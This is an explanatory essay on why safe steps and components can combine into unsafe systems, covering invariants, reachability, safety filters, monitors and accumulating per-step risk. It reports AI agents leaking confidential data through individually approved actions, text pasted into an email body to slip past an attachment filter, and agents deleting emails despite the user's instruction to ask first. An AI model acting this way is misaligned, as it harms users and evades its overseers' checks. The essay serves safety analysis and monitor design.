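# Why safety is not compositional: how safe steps and safe components can add up to an unsafe system

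## What it would mean for safety to compose

A property of a system is compositional if the whole has it whenever all the parts have it, given a stated way of combining them. Being made of steel is compositional, because steel parts bolted together make a steel whole. Safety, in the everyday sense of not causing harm, is not compositional, because a system can do damage even when each of its decisions passed a safety check and each of its parts met its specification. Software and aviation engineers have worked with this problem for decades. It now also concerns AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to take actions such as reading files, running code or sending messages.

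Suppose a company lets such an agent read a confidential file and send email. The agent reads the file, then emails a summary to someone outside the company. The rules permit each step, but together they leak the file's contents. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a slightly longer version. Asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team, an agent accesses a database, then customers' emails, then a working file, and finally sends a message containing raw customer data through an external mail service. A checker that judged one action at a time would probably approve all of them.

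The pattern predates language models. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) used almost the same pair of actions to illustrate a rule that a computer can enforce while a program runs: no message may be sent after the program has read a file. The enforcing mechanism starts in a state that allows every action. A file read moves it to a second state, which allows everything except a send. This takes only one more bit of memory than a check on single actions. This kind of leak is therefore detectable, but a check on single actions misses it because it depends on the order of two actions. However, after a single file read, the rule also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file.

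### Parts, steps and guarantees

A *component* is a part of a system that someone can specify and check separately, such as the file reader, the mail tool or the language model. A *layer* is a level of a system that acts on or supervises another, such as a planner above a controller or a safeguard around a model. A *step* is one decision and its effect, and a *run* is the whole sequence of steps (papers on agents often say "trajectory" or "trace").

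A *local guarantee* is a safety claim about one step or one component, such as "the file reader opens only files that this user may see." *System-level safety* is the claim that the whole system never causes a specified harm, in its environment and over its whole run. People who collect local guarantees usually want system-level safety, but getting from one to the other is difficult. A common way to do it is with an *invariant*, a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. If "the outbox contains no confidential text" is an invariant, the system will not leak confidential text by email, however long it runs.

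Many of the systems whose safety matters most control something physical. The standard model of these systems is a loop, which Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, describes in a column for Communications of the ACM. A controller compares the state of a process with its goals and sends commands to actuators, which change the process. Sensors then report the new state back to the controller. A *learned controller*, often a neural network, gets its behaviour from training rather than from written rules.

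*Open-loop verification* checks a network's outputs for given inputs, for instance that it never commands a climb when the sensor readings show another aircraft directly above. *Closed-loop verification* checks the network together with the aircraft it steers, over many steps. Leveson's column gives a reason to want closed-loop verification. According to the column, the most common cause of accidents from unsafe control is a controller whose internal model of the process is wrong. For example, a faulty sensor leads the controller to register a stall that is not happening, and it endangers a healthy aircraft by issuing the command that would end a stall. An open-loop check would pass this output because it was right for the input. A closed-loop check can catch the error if its model of the loop includes the faulty sensor.

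### Two meanings of "safety"

In formal verification, which proves things about programs, "safety" has a narrow meaning. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction precise by treating a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of runs. P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is a number i such that no continuation of the first i states of σ lies in P. In other words, a run that breaks the property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. "No send after a file read" is a safety property because an email can't be unsent.

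The bad thing in this definition doesn't have to hurt anyone. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples of a safety property is serving requests in the order they arrive.

Safety engineers use the word "safety" differently. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, defines it as freedom from losses that the system's stakeholders consider unacceptable. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to such a loss. The slides of Leveson's *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* list damage to reputation and intentional breaches of security among the losses, so the leaked file counts as one. Safety in this sense depends on the surroundings. Leveson's example is a gun that works equally reliably in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall but is safe to fire only in the desert.

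Some harms fall outside the formal definition, including leaks in the strict sense. Suppose the agent emails "lunch at noon". If it sends those words whatever the file contains, the email reveals nothing about the file. If it sends "noon" when the file mentions a merger and "one o'clock" when it does not, the same email reveals the merger. The two runs can be identical step for step, differing only in what the agent would have sent had the file been different. Schneider concludes that a mechanism that only watches a run cannot enforce exactly the absence of information flow. It has to enforce a stricter rule, which is why it blocks the email about lunch.

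Engineers still build systems from components, with great success. *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) explains how they can do so even though safety is not compositional. Predicting a system's behaviour from its components works well for properties that need to hold only most of the time, such as a laptop not locking up. It works less well for properties that must always hold, such as the laptop not catching fire, because investigations of those failures generally find an interaction that nobody expected. Rushby gives this as the reason the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aeroplanes and engines. The slides for Rushby's *Composition of Critical Properties* add propellers to that list and point out that a single component can easily make an aeroplane unsafe, though none can make it safe.

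*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the engineering view to AI. Scores on safety or alignment benchmarks describe the model, which is one component of the deployed system. Responsible design needs these scores, but they do not establish on their own that the system is safe. How to establish that is less settled. *Controlling interactions between components*, a guidance page from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, requires developers to find and mitigate unsafe interactions, but its entry on how to demonstrate this is "To be determined".

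### When guarantees add up

Formal safety properties do combine. Suppose component A ensures P in any surroundings, so that every run of every system containing A lies in P, and component B ensures Q in the same way. Then every run of a system containing both lies in P and in Q. The conjunction "P and Q" is also a safety property. A run that violates it must violate P or Q, say P. Because P is a safety property, the run has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P, or therefore into "P and Q". Alpern and Schneider state this result in topological terms, and Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, notes that it follows easily from the definition. Schneider applies it to monitors that halt a program just before it breaks a rule, and concludes that several monitors working together enforce all their rules.

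Properties in the class that Lamport named safety combine well, but liveness properties combine less well. For example, "the system eventually settles in state a for good" and "the system eventually settles in state b for good" are both liveness properties, but no run satisfies both.

The assumption that safe components combine into safe systems always holds for unconditional guarantees in the formal sense, so a flat denial that safety composes is too strong. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that the assumption fails for agentic AI. It can fail when safety means avoiding harm, and this can happen in two ways.

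P and Q may both hold without excluding the harm. Let P be "the file reader opens only files that this user may see" and Q be "the mail tool sends only to addresses that this user may write to". Both hold throughout the leak. The proofs of P and Q are correct, but they don't show that the system prevents leaks. Rushby's *Emergent Misbehavior* describes the general case, in which a team verifies its components and verifies that the design has properties P, Q and R, but the system then fails in operation through a property S that nobody had thought about. Stating S may even require terms that the component specifications lack. For example, a specification for a single car has no term for a traffic jam, and one for a file reader has no term for a leak.

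Alternatively, P may hold only under an assumption that B breaks. Lamport's 1977 paper illustrates this difficulty with a program that has two processes. A producer puts messages into a buffer of limited size, and a consumer takes them out. The consumer first tests whether the buffer is empty and takes a message only if it is not. On its own, the consumer is correct, because the statement "there is at least one message" is true after the test passes. But another process may act before the consumer takes the message. Lamport's method therefore also requires a proof that no step of one process can falsify a statement on which the other relies. The proof succeeds here because the producer only adds messages. If a second consumer runs the same code, however, both consumers can pass the test when the buffer holds only one message. After one takes that message, the other tries to take a message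 from an empty buffer.

Few useful components can keep their guarantees in every environment, and Lamport's book treats dependence on the environment as normal. The usual response is to write a component's assumptions next to its guarantee, as a *contract*, and then check that the other components meet those assumptions.

### Failure over time, between components and between layers

*Failure over time* can happen to a single actor whose steps all pass their checks. Dhodapkar and Pishori define safety drift as a case where every action counts as safe given its immediate context, but the run as a whole violates a safety property. The limit to immediate context matters because a check that could see the whole history could reject the email at the moment of sending. In physical systems even that check may come too late, since a car can reach a speed and position from which every remaining action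 ends in a crash.

*Failure between components* can occur even when no single part goes through a bad sequence. Suppose the agent is split in two. One half reads confidential files and posts summaries to a shared folder, and the other has no access to the files but mails the folder's contents to clients. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a minimal version of this, in which two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability alone can reach it by combining what they can do. Software engineers have long studied such cases under names like "architectural mismatch" and "feature interaction", as *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) recounts. The slides of the CPS Workshop's *Safety Critical Design Process* (2011) give an example of two car systems that are each safe on their own but conflict when combined. When the car ahead speeds up to avoid a merging vehicle,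 adaptive cruise control speeds up too, while the collision-avoidance system calls for slowing down.

*Failure between layers* arises when one level of a system supervises another and its guarantee depends on a false assumption about the level it supervises. Suppose a filter blocks any email from the agent with a confidential file attached, but the agent pastes the file's text into the body of the message. The filter meets its specification, but its designers assumed that files would leave only as attachments. Layers deserve separate treatment because people add them to make up for faults in the level below, and may check that level less carefully once the safeguard is in place.

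How one classifies a failure depends partly on where one draws the boundaries between components. The leak is a failure over time if the whole agent counts as one component, but a failure between components if the file reader and the mail tool count separately. Drawing a wider boundary does not remove the interactions inside it. Kroll and colleagues make this point about large AI models, noting that treating one as a single component combines a vast number of parts, inputs and human choices.

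### What a theorem, a proof, an experiment and an accident report can show

A theorem covers every system that satisfies its hypotheses, including systems nobody has built. *Safety is Non-Compositional* gives a counterexample with only three capabilities, which refutes the claim that separate checks always suffice. Only measurement can show how often real agents combine capabilities in this harmful way.

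A machine-checked proof removes most doubt about the reasoning, because a computer has verified each inference, but doubt about the model remains. Leveson argues in Communications of the ACM that formal verification can show only that two formal models agree, and that no complete discrete model of a complex physical system exists. Leveson adds that, among hundreds of software-related accidents seen over 40 years, none came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. This evidence deserves weight, but it probably understates what verification does. Testing and proof remove implementation errors before they can cause accidents, so such errors would be rare in accident files even if verification were preventing many accidents. Also, after an accident, people can nearly always name a requirement that was missing.

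Dhodapkar and Pishori tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks in a simulated workplace, for a total of 357 runs. By their labels, all 100 runs on research and communication tasks ended in a violation, compared with 4 of 90 on system administration tasks. These rates are specific to the model, tasks and labelling method. Most labels came from fixed rules about which tool the agent used and how sensitive the file was. The labelling could not account for an email's contents, so a properly cleaned summary might have counted as a leak.

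An accident report shows that a failure was possible in the real system, with its real operators and weather, which no theorem or simulation can do. It doesn't show how often the failure occurs, because nobody investigates the thousands of flights on which the same components interacted harmlessly. A record without accidents is even weaker evidence. Leveson argues in *Safety-III* that a long period without losses is evidence only about the conditions the system has already met, and that it tends to produce the overconfidence that precedes major accidents.

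## Why a run of safe steps can end in an unsafe state

A car approaches a wall at 20 m/s. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s each second, so it needs 4 seconds and 40 m to stop. Once a second, a checker tests the driver's next action and blocks it if the car would hit the wall within that second.

At 50 m from the wall, the driver coasts. After a second the car is at 30 m and has hit nothing, so the step was safe by the checker's rule. The checker also allows another second of coasting, because the car would still be 10 m from the wall. But full braking from 30 m already ends in an impact after 2 seconds, at 10 m/s. If the driver coasts again, the car reaches 10 m, where the checker forbids coasting for the first time. Full braking from there ends in an impact at 17 m/s. The last point at which braking could have prevented an impact was 40 m from the wall, which the car passed a second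 and a half before the checker forbade coasting.

According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that actions that seem to violate nothing can lead to states where failure is unavoidable. For example, a robot can be well clear of an obstacle and still be bound to hit it because of its speed, its orientation or a moving object nearby (Derajić, 2026, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*).

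A better checker uses the stopping distance, which is v²/2a for a car with speed v and maximum deceleration a. It allows a step only if v² ≤ 2ad afterwards, where d is the distance left. The condition holds at 50 m (400 ≤ 500) but would fail after a second of coasting (400 > 300), so the checker forbids coasting. Braking at 2.4 m/s² for that second is enough to meet the condition, so the driver doesn't need to make an emergency stop. The new checker looks no further ahead than the old one and differs only in the condition it tests.

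### Conditions that every step preserves

The condition v² ≤ 2ad works for runs of any length because it is an *inductive invariant*. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, list the three things one has to prove about such a condition:

1. It is true at the start. Here, 400 ≤ 500.
2. Every step preserves it. If it holds before any step the system can take, it holds afterwards.
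3. It implies safety. If v² ≤ 2ad, then d cannot be negative, so the car has not gone into the wall. (A car that stops exactly at the wall counts as safe.)

The first two make the condition true after one step, therefore after two, and so on for any number of steps. The third guarantees that the system is safe whenever the condition is true, so nobody has to examine a whole run to show that it stays safe.

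For the car, the checker meets the second obligation by allowing only steps that keep the condition true. This works only if such a step always exists, because refusing every step would not stop a moving car. Full braking is always available, and it keeps the condition true. For a car moving at 5 m/s or more, one second of full braking lowers the speed by 5 m/s and the distance to the wall by v − 2.5 metres. The left side of the condition, v², then falls by 10v − 25. The right side, which is 10d for this car, falls by the same amount, so the condition still holds. A slower car stops within the second, before it reaches the wall.

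The condition "distance above zero" meets the first and third obligations but fails the second. A car 10 m from the wall at 20 m/s satisfies it, but a second of full braking would still carry the car 7.5 m past the wall's position. The old checker's condition, "no collision in the next second", also fails the second obligation. It holds for a car 30 m from the wall at the same speed, but no longer holds after the car coasts for a second.

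A condition can hold on every run and still not be inductive. Zhou and Tripakis use a counter that goes 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0, adding one at every number except 3. The statement "the counter is never 5" is true but not inductive, because it allows 4, and the counter's rule would turn 4 into 5. The proof also needs the fact that the counter never reaches 4. The statement "the counter is between 0 and 3" includes that fact and passes all three tests. Similarly, a car under the better checker never goes past the wall, but the proof needs the stronger condition about speed.

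### Which states can be kept safe

A set C of safe states is a *controlled invariant set* if every state x in C has an allowed action u for which the next state, f(x, u), is also in C. The parked cars form such a set, and so do all the cars with v² ≤ 2ad. The union of controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant, because the action that keeps a state in its original set also keeps it in the union. There is therefore a largest such set, which control engineers call the *viability kernel*. From any state outside it, every course of action eventually leads to failure.

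For the braking car, the kernel is the set where v² ≤ 2ad. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) uses the same formula, in different notation, in an example where a vehicle on a plane has to stay clear of two walls and the two conditions can conflict.

Most systems have no such formula, so engineers have to compute the kernel. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) gives the standard algorithm. It starts with K₀, the set of all states that are not yet failures. Each pass then forms Kₙ₊₁ by keeping only the states of Kₙ from which some action leads back into Kₙ. The algorithm stops when a pass removes nothing.

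A toy car has speeds from 0 to 3 and distances from 0 to 6 cells, which gives 28 states. In each step it moves forward by its speed, then speeds up by one, slows down by one or stays at the same speed. The table gives the smallest distance that the algorithm keeps at each speed.

| Speed | At the start | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
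| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The first pass removes the six states whose next move hits the wall. The second removes three more. At speed 2 and distance 2, for instance, the car arrives at the wall with a speed of at least 1, and the first pass removed every such state. The third pass removes speed 3 at distance 5, and the fourth removes nothing. Eighteen states remain. Among them, the shortest distances at speeds 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 3 and 6, which are the stopping distances 1, 2 + 1 and 3 + 2 + 1.

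After n passes, the remaining states are those from which the car can avoid the wall for n steps. The one-second checker effectively stops after the first pass.

### Why the computation gets expensive

On a finite grid the algorithm must finish, because every pass but the last removes at least one state. It may not finish without a grid, and *Controlled invariant sets* (2021) notes that the classical procedure applies in theory to any system that moves in discrete steps but is not guaranteed to finish.

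Grids have a different problem, which is that they grow exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, two variables give 10,000 states, four give 100 million and six give a trillion. Liniger and Lygeros computed kernels for a miniature race car described by four variables: two for position, one for heading and one for its current mode of driving. Their grids had about 66 million and 157 million points. The basic algorithm took 5 hours on the coarser grid and 12 on the finer one. A more cautious version, which also accounts for states between grid points, took 44 and 110 hours. Only about 35% of the grid points on the track were in the kernel. At the rest, the car was still on the track but was certain to leave it.

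Hardware has since become much faster. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solve a four-variable pursuit problem in 16 milliseconds on a single workstation graphics card, with 31 grid points per variable. With 51 points per variable, the grid has seven times as many cells and the time rises to 0.22 seconds, too slow for the 30 updates a second they aim for. They write that the exponential scaling is "unchanged by this work".

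Their method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, is the continuous-time counterpart of the algorithm above. It assigns each state a value, which is the smallest margin from failure over time under the best control and the worst disturbance. For the braking car, with no disturbance, the value is d − v²/2a. It is 10 m at the start and −10 m after the coasting step, and a negative value means the crash is unavoidable.

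There are two ways to avoid using a grid. For linear systems, researchers can use the system's geometry, as *Computing control invariant sets in high dimension is easy* (2018) does to approximate the largest set for a system with 30 state variables. For nonlinear systems, they train a neural network to approximate the value. Derajić does this for systems with up to 13 variables, and *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports benchmark problems with up to 80.

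*ConDR* (2026) explains that neural methods recover the true value only in the limit where their error vanishes everywhere. It therefore trains the network so that its errors enlarge the unsafe set. Derajić instead uses the fact that the value never exceeds the current distance to an obstacle, so the network learns only how much to subtract from that distance. For the braking car, that amount would be the stopping distance. The predicted safe set then cannot contain the obstacle itself, however inaccurate the network is, but it can still contain doomed states if the network subtracts too little.

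### Planners and safety filters

Many robots and vehicles use *model predictive control*. At each step, the controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead and carries out only the first action of the plan. A plan that avoids every obstacle through its last step may still end in a doomed state, in which case a later planning problem has no solution. *Recursive feasibility* rules this out. It means that if the first planning problem has a solution, so do all the later ones.

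*Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Fink, 2021) demonstrates this failure in an example much like the braking car. An object at position 7.3 or so moves at speed 10 towards a position limit of 10, and can brake at up to 20. Stopping takes about half a second, but the controller plans only a quarter of a second ahead. It finds a plan five times. On the sixth attempt no plan exists, and the simulation stops with an error.

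Fink then requires every plan to end inside a controlled invariant set, one where some action always keeps the object inside. With this *terminal set*, the controller brakes at full power from the start and stays within the limit. The proof that the controller always has a valid plan starts with the old plan and drops the action just carried out. Because the old plan ended inside the terminal set, some action keeps the object there for one more step. Adding that action to the end gives a valid new plan, though the controller may find a better one.

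A long enough plan would also keep the system safe without a terminal set. For the car in the first example, 4 seconds would be enough. In general, though, nobody can know the required length, according to *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023). Both guarantees assume that the model is correct and nothing disturbs the system.

In *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control*, Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues (2025) tested controllers with and without an approximate terminal set on a simulated three-joint robot arm, running each controller 500 times at each of three safety margins. Controllers that steered towards a safe set learned by a neural network completed more tasks and broke fewer limits than a controller with no terminal set. The learned set had not been proved to be controlled invariant, however, and the paper's new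 controller failed in 13.4% of runs with a 2% margin and 1.8% with a 15% margin. This is good evidence that approximate sets help, but a controller that still fails in 1.8% of runs does not have recursive feasibility.

A *safety filter* applies the same idea to a controller that someone else built. It consists of a monitor, a fallback controller and a rule for switching to the fallback. The filter allows a proposed action if it keeps the system inside the controlled invariant set, and otherwise the fallback takes over. For the car, the filter would not intervene until the driver's next action would break v² ≤ 2ad, and would then brake.

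*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applied this design to language models. In one experiment, a model steered a simulated car between obstacles using only written descriptions of the scene. One monitor had learned to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. The researchers paired it with a fallback that reached the goal safely in 82% of runs when driving alone, but the pair did little better than the unprotected model. The monitor had learned to recognise crashes but not states in which a crash had become inevitable, so it handed over control too late. A monitor and fallback trained together on long-run outcomes did better, but the monitor gave a warning in only 56% of the cases where the fallback could not rescue the car. The experiment supports the design of the filter, but the filter's learned parts do not carry the guarantee that an exact kernel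 would give.

### Properties that depend on history

Speed and distance can be measured in the present, but other properties depend on what has already happened. Suppose an agent may spend $50 in total, and a checker blocks any single purchase above $20. Three $20 purchases each pass the check but together exceed the budget. Lowering the per-purchase limit only delays the problem, because enough small purchases will exceed any budget.

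No check on the current step alone can do better, because the violation depends on earlier actions. Such a check misses the leaked file for the same reason.

The remedy is to add the relevant part of the history to the state. For the budget, this is the running total s. The checker allows a purchase of price p only if s + p ≤ 50, and then adds p to the total. The condition s ≤ 50 is true at the start and every allowed purchase preserves it, so the agent stays within its budget.

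For the file and the email, the relevant history is the single bit in Schneider's rule, which the automaton below refines by distinguishing confidential files from others and outside recipients from colleagues:

| Current state | Reads an ordinary file | Reads a confidential file | Emails a colleague | Emails an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Exposed | Clean | Clean |
| Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Blocked |

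The checker still judges one action at a time. The automaton starts in "clean", and each entry gives its state after the action. The inductive invariant is that the automaton is in "exposed" whenever the agent has read a confidential file, and that no email to an outsider has followed such a read. Both parts are true at the start. Reading a confidential file preserves them because it moves the automaton to "exposed". Emailing an outsider preserves them because it can happen only in "clean", when the agent has not read a confidential file.

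A checker needs to remember the right information, which may be very little. One that keeps the last 100 actions in full would miss a leak if the agent read the file, saved a note, took 100 harmless actions and then mailed the note. The single bit that records whether the agent has read the file is enough to catch this. The checker also has to track every route the information can take. If a colleague's agent forwards the email to an outsider, a checker that monitors only the first agent will miss it.

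In both examples the checker can always refuse. An agent that does not buy or send anything stays within the rules, so these systems have no doomed states. This changes once a deadline applies. In another of Pandya and colleagues' experiments, a shopping agent starts with too much in its cart and may remove at most five items before checkout, when the total must be under $50. If r removals remain, the cart can still be saved only if its total without the r most expensive items is under $50. This condition plays the same role as v² ≤ 2ad. Removing one of the r most expensive items preserves it, but removing a cheap item can break it permanently, even though the total goes down. A small Llama model made this mistake in the illustrated run, removing items while more expensive ones remained. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without special training, met the budget from seven of the eight starting carts, as did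 Pandya and colleagues' trained guardrail.

### What it takes to find an inductive condition

Checking one step at a time is sound when the checked condition is inductive, the system starts in a state that satisfies it, and some allowed action always keeps it true. Finding such a condition is the difficult part.

The check requires a model of what each action will do. For the car, the safety condition depends on the braking power, a. If a wet road halves a to 2.5 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 80 m to stop. A checker that assumes a dry road would accept that car 45 m from the wall, and the car would hit the wall at about 13 m/s even if it braked fully from there. Assuming the lowest braking power that could occur protects against this, but the car must then drive more slowly on dry days. Weekly and Bayen instead suggest recomputing the safe set while the car drives, using its current estimate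 of the friction.

The checker also needs accurate information about the state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) points out that standard reachability analysis assumes the controller has access to the true state. If a sensor reads 5 m too long and the car begins to brake when the reading is 40 m, the car hits the wall at about 7 m/s. If the error has a known limit, the designer can subtract that limit from every reading, but without one the designer cannot prove that the car will stop in time.

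Then someone has to find a condition of the right strength. A condition that is too weak, like "distance above zero", lets in states from which a step leads to failure. "The car is parked" is inductive but too strong, because it excludes the starting state and most useful driving. A failed proof helps with the search by producing a state where the condition holds and a step that breaks it, which often suggests what to add. Checking a candidate is usually easier than finding one, but it becomes hard when the controller is a neural network, so Zhou and Tripakis's method takes the candidate as given and checks whether it is inductive.

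There is often no model that can predict the effects of an AI agent's actions. Enforcing the file rule requires only a log of reads and sends, because the forbidden event appears in the log. Enforcing a rule such as "do not cause the customer a financial loss" requires predicting how markets, other people and other software will respond to each action. Pandya and colleagues trained their guardrails in simulators that reliably reported whether a run had ended in harm, but they acknowledge that many settings where agents work have no such simulator.

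## How small risks per step add up over long runs

When a system involves randomness, or nobody has found an inductive condition for it, each step usually carries a small chance of a violation. The *hazard rate* at step t, or h(t), is the probability of a first violation at that step, given that none has happened before. A run stays safe for T steps only if it survives each one in turn, so the probability that it does is (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)). If the hazard rate is the same number p at every step, the probability of at least one violation is

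1 − (1 − p)^T.

| Hazard rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

If each step is safe 99.9% of the time, a run of 1,000 steps is more likely than not to include a violation. Keeping the risk for that run to 1% requires a risk per step of about 1 in 100,000. When the total risk is small, it is close to the risk per step multiplied by the number of steps, so a run ten times as long needs about one-tenth the risk per step to keep the total the same.

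If the hazard rate is constant, a tester needs about 300,000 steps without a violation to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.00001 per step. With the same number of steps, the tester could instead watch 300 complete runs of 1,000 steps each. If none contains a violation, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such runs do, even if the hazard rate isn't constant.

### When the steps are not independent

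The product above does not assume that steps are independent, because each hazard rate takes the earlier steps into account. But people often know only how frequently each step goes wrong across all runs. Then the probability of a violation somewhere in the run is at least the largest single-step probability and at most the sum of them all. The upper limit is called the *union bound*.

If each of 1,000 steps goes wrong in 0.1% of runs, the share of runs in which at least one step goes wrong can be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. It is 0.1% if one run in 1,000 starts with a broken sensor that makes every step go wrong, and the other runs are safe. If instead exactly one step goes wrong in every run, chosen at random from the 1,000, each step still has a 0.1% failure rate but no run is safe.

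Averages over different deployments can mislead in the same way. Suppose 10% of deployments have a hazard rate of 1% per step and the rest have none. The average at the first step is 0.1%, so the constant-rate formula would predict violations in 63% of runs of 1,000 steps. Only 10% of runs would actually have violations, because the risky deployments fail early and the others never do.

### Runs that never end

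With a constant hazard rate above zero, the probability of staying safe forever is zero. If the rate falls over time, that probability depends on how fast it falls. If h(t) = 1/(t + 1)², starting from t = 1, the first rates are 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16, and the probability of surviving T steps is (T + 2)/(2T + 2), which approaches one half as T grows. If the rate falls more slowly, as h(t) = 1/(t + 1), the survival probability is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which equals 1/(T + 1) after T steps and approaches zero.

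In general, a run has a positive chance of staying safe forever exactly when its hazard rates add up to a finite number and none of them equals 1. The chance of getting safely through a step with hazard rate x is 1 − x, which is never more than e^(−x). The chance of getting safely through every step so far is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of their hazard rates, which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the rates after some step add up to less than one half. By the union bound, a run that safely reaches that step has a better than even chance of staying safe forever.

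Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, apply this reasoning to AI agents. GHOST is their name for a failure in which an agent completes a task but breaks a safety rule that the user stated many turns earlier. For example, the user asks the agent to get approval before deleting any email, and much later the agent resumes cleaning the inbox and deletes emails without asking. Their theorem counts the occasions on which the agent could break the rule, rather than the turns of the conversation. It makes two assumptions:

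1. Such occasions keep arising without end.
2. There are fixed numbers ε(1), ε(2) and so on, whose sum is infinite, such that after every safe history the hazard rate on occasion k is at least ε(k).

Under these assumptions, the agent eventually breaks the rule with probability 1. The proof is the exponential argument above, with the ε(k) in place of the hazard rates. The agent's outputs need not be independent, because the proof allows the hazard rate to depend on everything that has happened so far. If every ε(k) equals a constant ε > 0, the probability of a violation within n occasions is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

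The second assumption is demanding. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed the failure in 11.5% of cases, but this is an average over test cases and doesn't establish a minimum risk after every safe history. They also say that their result does not mean every agent must eventually fail. They give the example of hazard rates of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which are never zero but leave about a 29% chance of staying safe forever. Still, an agent that keeps doing similar work with an unchanged model probably has a roughly constant hazard rate, and reducing that rate slowly may not be enough. A hazard rate of 1/t, for example, halves each time the number of steps doubles, but its sum is still infinite.

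The other way to survive an unbounded run is to reach a state from which the hazard rate stays zero. A set of states is *absorbing* if a system that enters it stays there with probability 1, which makes it the probabilistic counterpart of an invariant set. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes*, study systems whose next state depends, by fixed probabilities, only on the current one. They show that if the safe set is closed and bounded and the probabilities vary smoothly enough with the state, the system can stay safe forever with positive probability only if the safe set contains an absorbing set. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion for systems in which a controller chooses the actions.

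For a drone hovering in gusty wind, an absorbing region is one that the drone never leaves once it is inside. If gusts can be arbitrarily strong, however rarely, no bounded region is absorbing, and the drone will eventually leave whatever region it is meant to stay in. If gusts have a maximum strength that the motors can overcome, an absorbing region can exist.

Tkachev and Abate also show that a tiny modelling error in each step can make the predicted probability of staying safe forever completely wrong. Suppose a system stays safe forever with probability 1 from some states. If it is changed to have a tiny extra chance of jumping to an unsafe state at each step, the probability of staying safe forever drops to zero, however small that chance is.

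### Certificates for systems with randomness

The previous section proved safety with a condition that every step preserves. A *stochastic barrier certificate* does something similar for a system with randomness, where no useful condition may hold with certainty. Anand, Murali and colleagues call such certificates inductive "expectation" invariants. A certificate is a function B that assigns a number to each state, roughly measuring danger. It has to meet four conditions:

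1. B is never negative.
2. B is at most γ in every starting state, where γ is a number below 1.
3. B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
4. From every safe state, the expected value of B after the next step is no higher than its present value.

A quantity that satisfies the fourth condition is called a *supermartingale*. The conditions guarantee that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most γ. We can show this by freezing each run when it becomes unsafe. The average of B over all runs then starts at γ or less and never rises. If a fraction q of runs has become unsafe, B is at least 1 in those runs and at least 0 in the rest, so the average is at least q. Therefore q cannot exceed γ.

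Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with positions 0 to 10. Position 10 is the top of a staircase, and position 0 is a dock where the robot stops for good. Everywhere else, it moves one position up or down with equal probability. The function B(x) = x/10 meets all four conditions because the robot's expected position never changes. A robot that starts at position 2 therefore has at most a 20% chance of ever falling down the stairs, and the bound is exact here.

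If a wall replaces the dock, a robot at position 0 always moves back to 1. The corridor no longer has an absorbing set, and the robot is certain to fall eventually. The fourth condition fails at position 0, where B is sure to rise from 0 to 0.1. A weaker condition is enough to bound the risk over a limited number of steps. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) allows the expected value of B to rise by up to a constant c per step, and bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state within N steps by γ + cN.

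For the robot with the wall, B(x) = x/10 has c = 0.1 and gives a bound of 220% over 20 steps, which is useless. B(x) = x²/100 has c = 0.01 and γ = 0.04, so its bound is 24% over 20 steps and reaches 100% after 96. The true probability over 20 steps is about 8.6%. Both certificates are valid, but the bound one can prove depends heavily on which function one finds.

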